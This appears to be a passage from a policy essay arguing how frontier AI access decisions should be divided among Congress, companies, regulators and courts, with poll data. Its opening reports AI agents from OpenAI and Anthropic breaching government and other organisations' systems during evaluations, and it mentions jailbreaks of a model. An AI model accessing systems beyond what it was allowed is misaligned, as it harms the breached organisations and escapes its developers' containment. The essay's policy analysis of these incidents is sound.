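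Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI's models also compromised systems belonging to the Australian and Canadian governments. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the company's agents had also accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the US financial markets regulator, and that OpenAI did not notice. Anthropic had similar failures. According to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

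In these incidents the companies failed to contain a model, which is a different failure from choosing the wrong customers. But when a developer learns of an attack only after the victim has announced it, outsiders have something to add.

Companies also have money at stake. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of their safety concerns are "very genuinely held", but that the companies are vulnerable to cheaper open-weight rivals. An executive can sincerely believe that a capability needs strict limits and still profit when the limits fall on a competitor. This conflict of interest is a reason not to let companies write the criteria alone, though they could still handle individual applications, which they do quickly.

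### Leaving it to the president

Unlike any company, the executive branch has secret intelligence about who is planning attacks, and it is led by a president whom voters chose. An official who knows that criminals are targeting water systems could move the Portuguese company up the list without revealing how he knows.

In June, though, the warning came from Amazon. Rasser describes a 24-hour scramble after Andy Jassy passed his researchers' findings to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked the findings before the order went out. Officials may also have had intelligence, but they have not said so.

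Secrecy weakens the electoral argument because voters can't judge a framework they aren't allowed to read. Members of Congress are elected too, and an official who applies an unpublished framework has only the president's authority, rather than the authority of both elected branches that a published statute would provide.

Broad discretion also lets officials punish companies they dislike. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, now a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, expects the government to use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato, a libertarian think tank, goes too far in arguing that such companies cannot get a court to examine the decision. Anthropic persuaded a judge to strike down one of Hegseth's designations. But that judge could compare the designation with a definition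 in a statute, and a court has much less to judge a decision against when the framework is unpublished.

Intelligence agencies have a conflict of interest too. Dean Ball argued on Hyperdimensional that governments sometimes keep software flaws secret so they can use them for espionage or attack. The National Security Agency has used Mythos, and the agency's director decides which models the June framework covers. Like the AEC, the agency has its own uses for the technology it judges.

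Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that officials largely left open-source developers out of the framework's preview. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing the level of computing or capability that triggers a review, which would still give developers fair warning. OpenAI went along with the approval of GPT-5.6's customers, but RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

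### A regulator under a statute

People who apply to the Select Agent Program can read most of the grounds for refusal beforehand. A law on AI could likewise give applicants criteria they can prepare for, and let them go to court if the agency gets a decision wrong. But the AEC also had a statute, and it still hid its safety experts' doubts about the Fermi reactor.

Rasser's proposal tries to prevent a repeat. Congress would build a new agency around CAISI, which would examine each frontier model for 30 days before release and have outsiders validate its findings. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check a specific claim. It could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless it produced a written determination within 30 days. The remedies would depend on the danger:

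- For a narrow jailbreak, the company would have to patch the model and monitor its use.
- If the model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the company would have to narrow access and keep better logs.
- If users could get round the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the agency would temporarily restrict the model.
- Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order.

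If Anthropic was right about the Amazon jailbreak, Fable 5 needed only a patch and some monitoring.

Rasser argues that an agency could review a frontier model in 72 hours, even though its developer has spent months testing it, because the agency would check one claim against results it already had. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five large developers. A 72-hour check could work for the main factual dispute in June, which was whether other public models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, but three days would be too short to establish that no worse jailbreak existed.

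To keep companies from capturing the agency, Rasser would give its leaders fixed, staggered terms, fund it from the federal budget instead of industry fees, and make it publish unclassified findings. He thinks the risk of capture would be strictly lower than it is now. That seems too confident, because the AEC also had staggered terms for its commissioners and funding from Congress, yet it still favoured reactors. A duty to publish would probably have helped more, because the governor of Michigan could then have read the experts' doubts about the Fermi reactor before the AEC granted the permit.

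Money should not be the obstacle, since Rasser cites an estimate of $84 million a year for a properly equipped CAISI, about the price of one F-35 fighter. A larger problem is that his agency would judge models rather than decisions about who may use them, so the Portuguese water company would still have nowhere to appeal.

### Regular inspections and private auditors

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, suggests regularly assessing the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, instead of treating release as the main checkpoint. She told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*) that companies are in such a hurry to launch that testing before release could easily be rushed.

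The agent incidents support her view, because they happened during evaluations inside the companies, and at least one of the Anthropic models was internal. A review just before public release could have come too late. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about four months, so a regulator that relied only on quarterly visits might not see a model until it was already on sale. It could also do a short check before each release.

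Private auditors could do much of the work under a public licence, as accountants do when they audit company finances. The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Görgen objects that the accord names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

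A company that hires its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Rasser wants several accredited evaluators to compete, which he considers a protection against capture. But competition could make them more lenient if companies choose among them. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditors itself.

### Releasing models to everyone

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues against trusting either companies or officials to decide who gets access. It argues that restrictions put power over AI in a few hands and only delay attackers until an equivalent open-weight model appears. Meanwhile, the administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological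 revolution has brought calls for political control. That is probably true, but some of those calls were right, including the call to license reactors.

The delay may be short. Stimson cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla put the gap at just over four months in September. On those figures, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been expected between August 2026 and January 2027. But the estimates are for models in general, and the gap in hacking ability may be larger or smaller.

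Restricting a model for a few months is valuable if defenders use the time. By October, maintainers had released patches for perhaps 7% of the flaws that Anthropic and its partners had found. This supports Stimson's demand for more spending on repairs, but it doesn't support immediate release. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's parameters in April, attackers would have had the model while nearly all of those flaws were open. Stimson concedes that temporary restriction may have been right in that case.

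Its distrust of gatekeepers is a good reason for a time limit. Once anyone can download a model with the same ability, restricting the hosted one mostly hinders people who obey the rules. But a company could abuse such a limit to avoid a review, according to a reader's comment on Hyperdimensional. It could publish its new model's parameters, or train an older model to hack and publish that. The law would therefore have to cover the first open-weight release of a dangerous capability.

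### What Americans believe

Polls measure only whether people believe an arrangement is legitimate. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, while Fable 5 was offline. Asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% chose neither. Four in five would let the government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk", and 89% supported independent review before deployment.

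Other polls show similar distrust of companies acting alone:

- In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73% said AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*).
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 adults, found that people wanted companies and the government to share responsibility.
- Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 86% support for independent safety standards.

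Many Americans have doubts about the government as well. In an October AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). ITIF (2026) polled 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before Hegseth announced the designation of Anthropic. Among those who knew of the dispute, 50% thought penalising the company was overreach and 35% thought it necessary.

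*The AI Safety Majority*, by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that support for oversight among 1,007 likely voters ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question was worded. Verasight's phrase "found to pose a risk" assumes that somebody has already settled the hardest question, which in June was whether Fable 5 posed a risk. The polls still suggest that many Americans would accept a government decision more readily if someone independent had checked the evidence, but they don't show what people in Portugal would accept.

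### Dividing the decision

Companies, legislators and regulators are each good at a different part of the job, so the law should divide it between them. Congress should set the criteria, because they involve ranking customers, such as a water company against a bank, and voters can hold legislators to account for the ranking. Companies should apply the criteria to individual customers, since they can answer within days. A regulator like Rasser's should inspect the models before release and at regular intervals, and hear appeals from customers a company has refused.

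The president could still block an applicant because of secret intelligence, provided a judge with a security clearance could examine the intelligence. An emergency order against a whole model should need a judge's approval within days. Both rules would slow officials a little, but they would make it much harder to use national security as a pretext.

Appeals would overwhelm a small regulator if every disappointed customer could file one. Congress could limit appeals to organisations that run essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, and have the regulator decide them on written evidence within a few weeks. Congress can't give Portuguese voters a say in the decision, but it could let the regulator accept a Portuguese agency's inspection of the water company and hear the company's appeal on the same terms as an American company's.

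Congress has not passed such a law. In the meantime, Anthropic and OpenAI could appoint an outside arbiter for hospitals and utilities they turn away, and promise by contract to follow its rulings.
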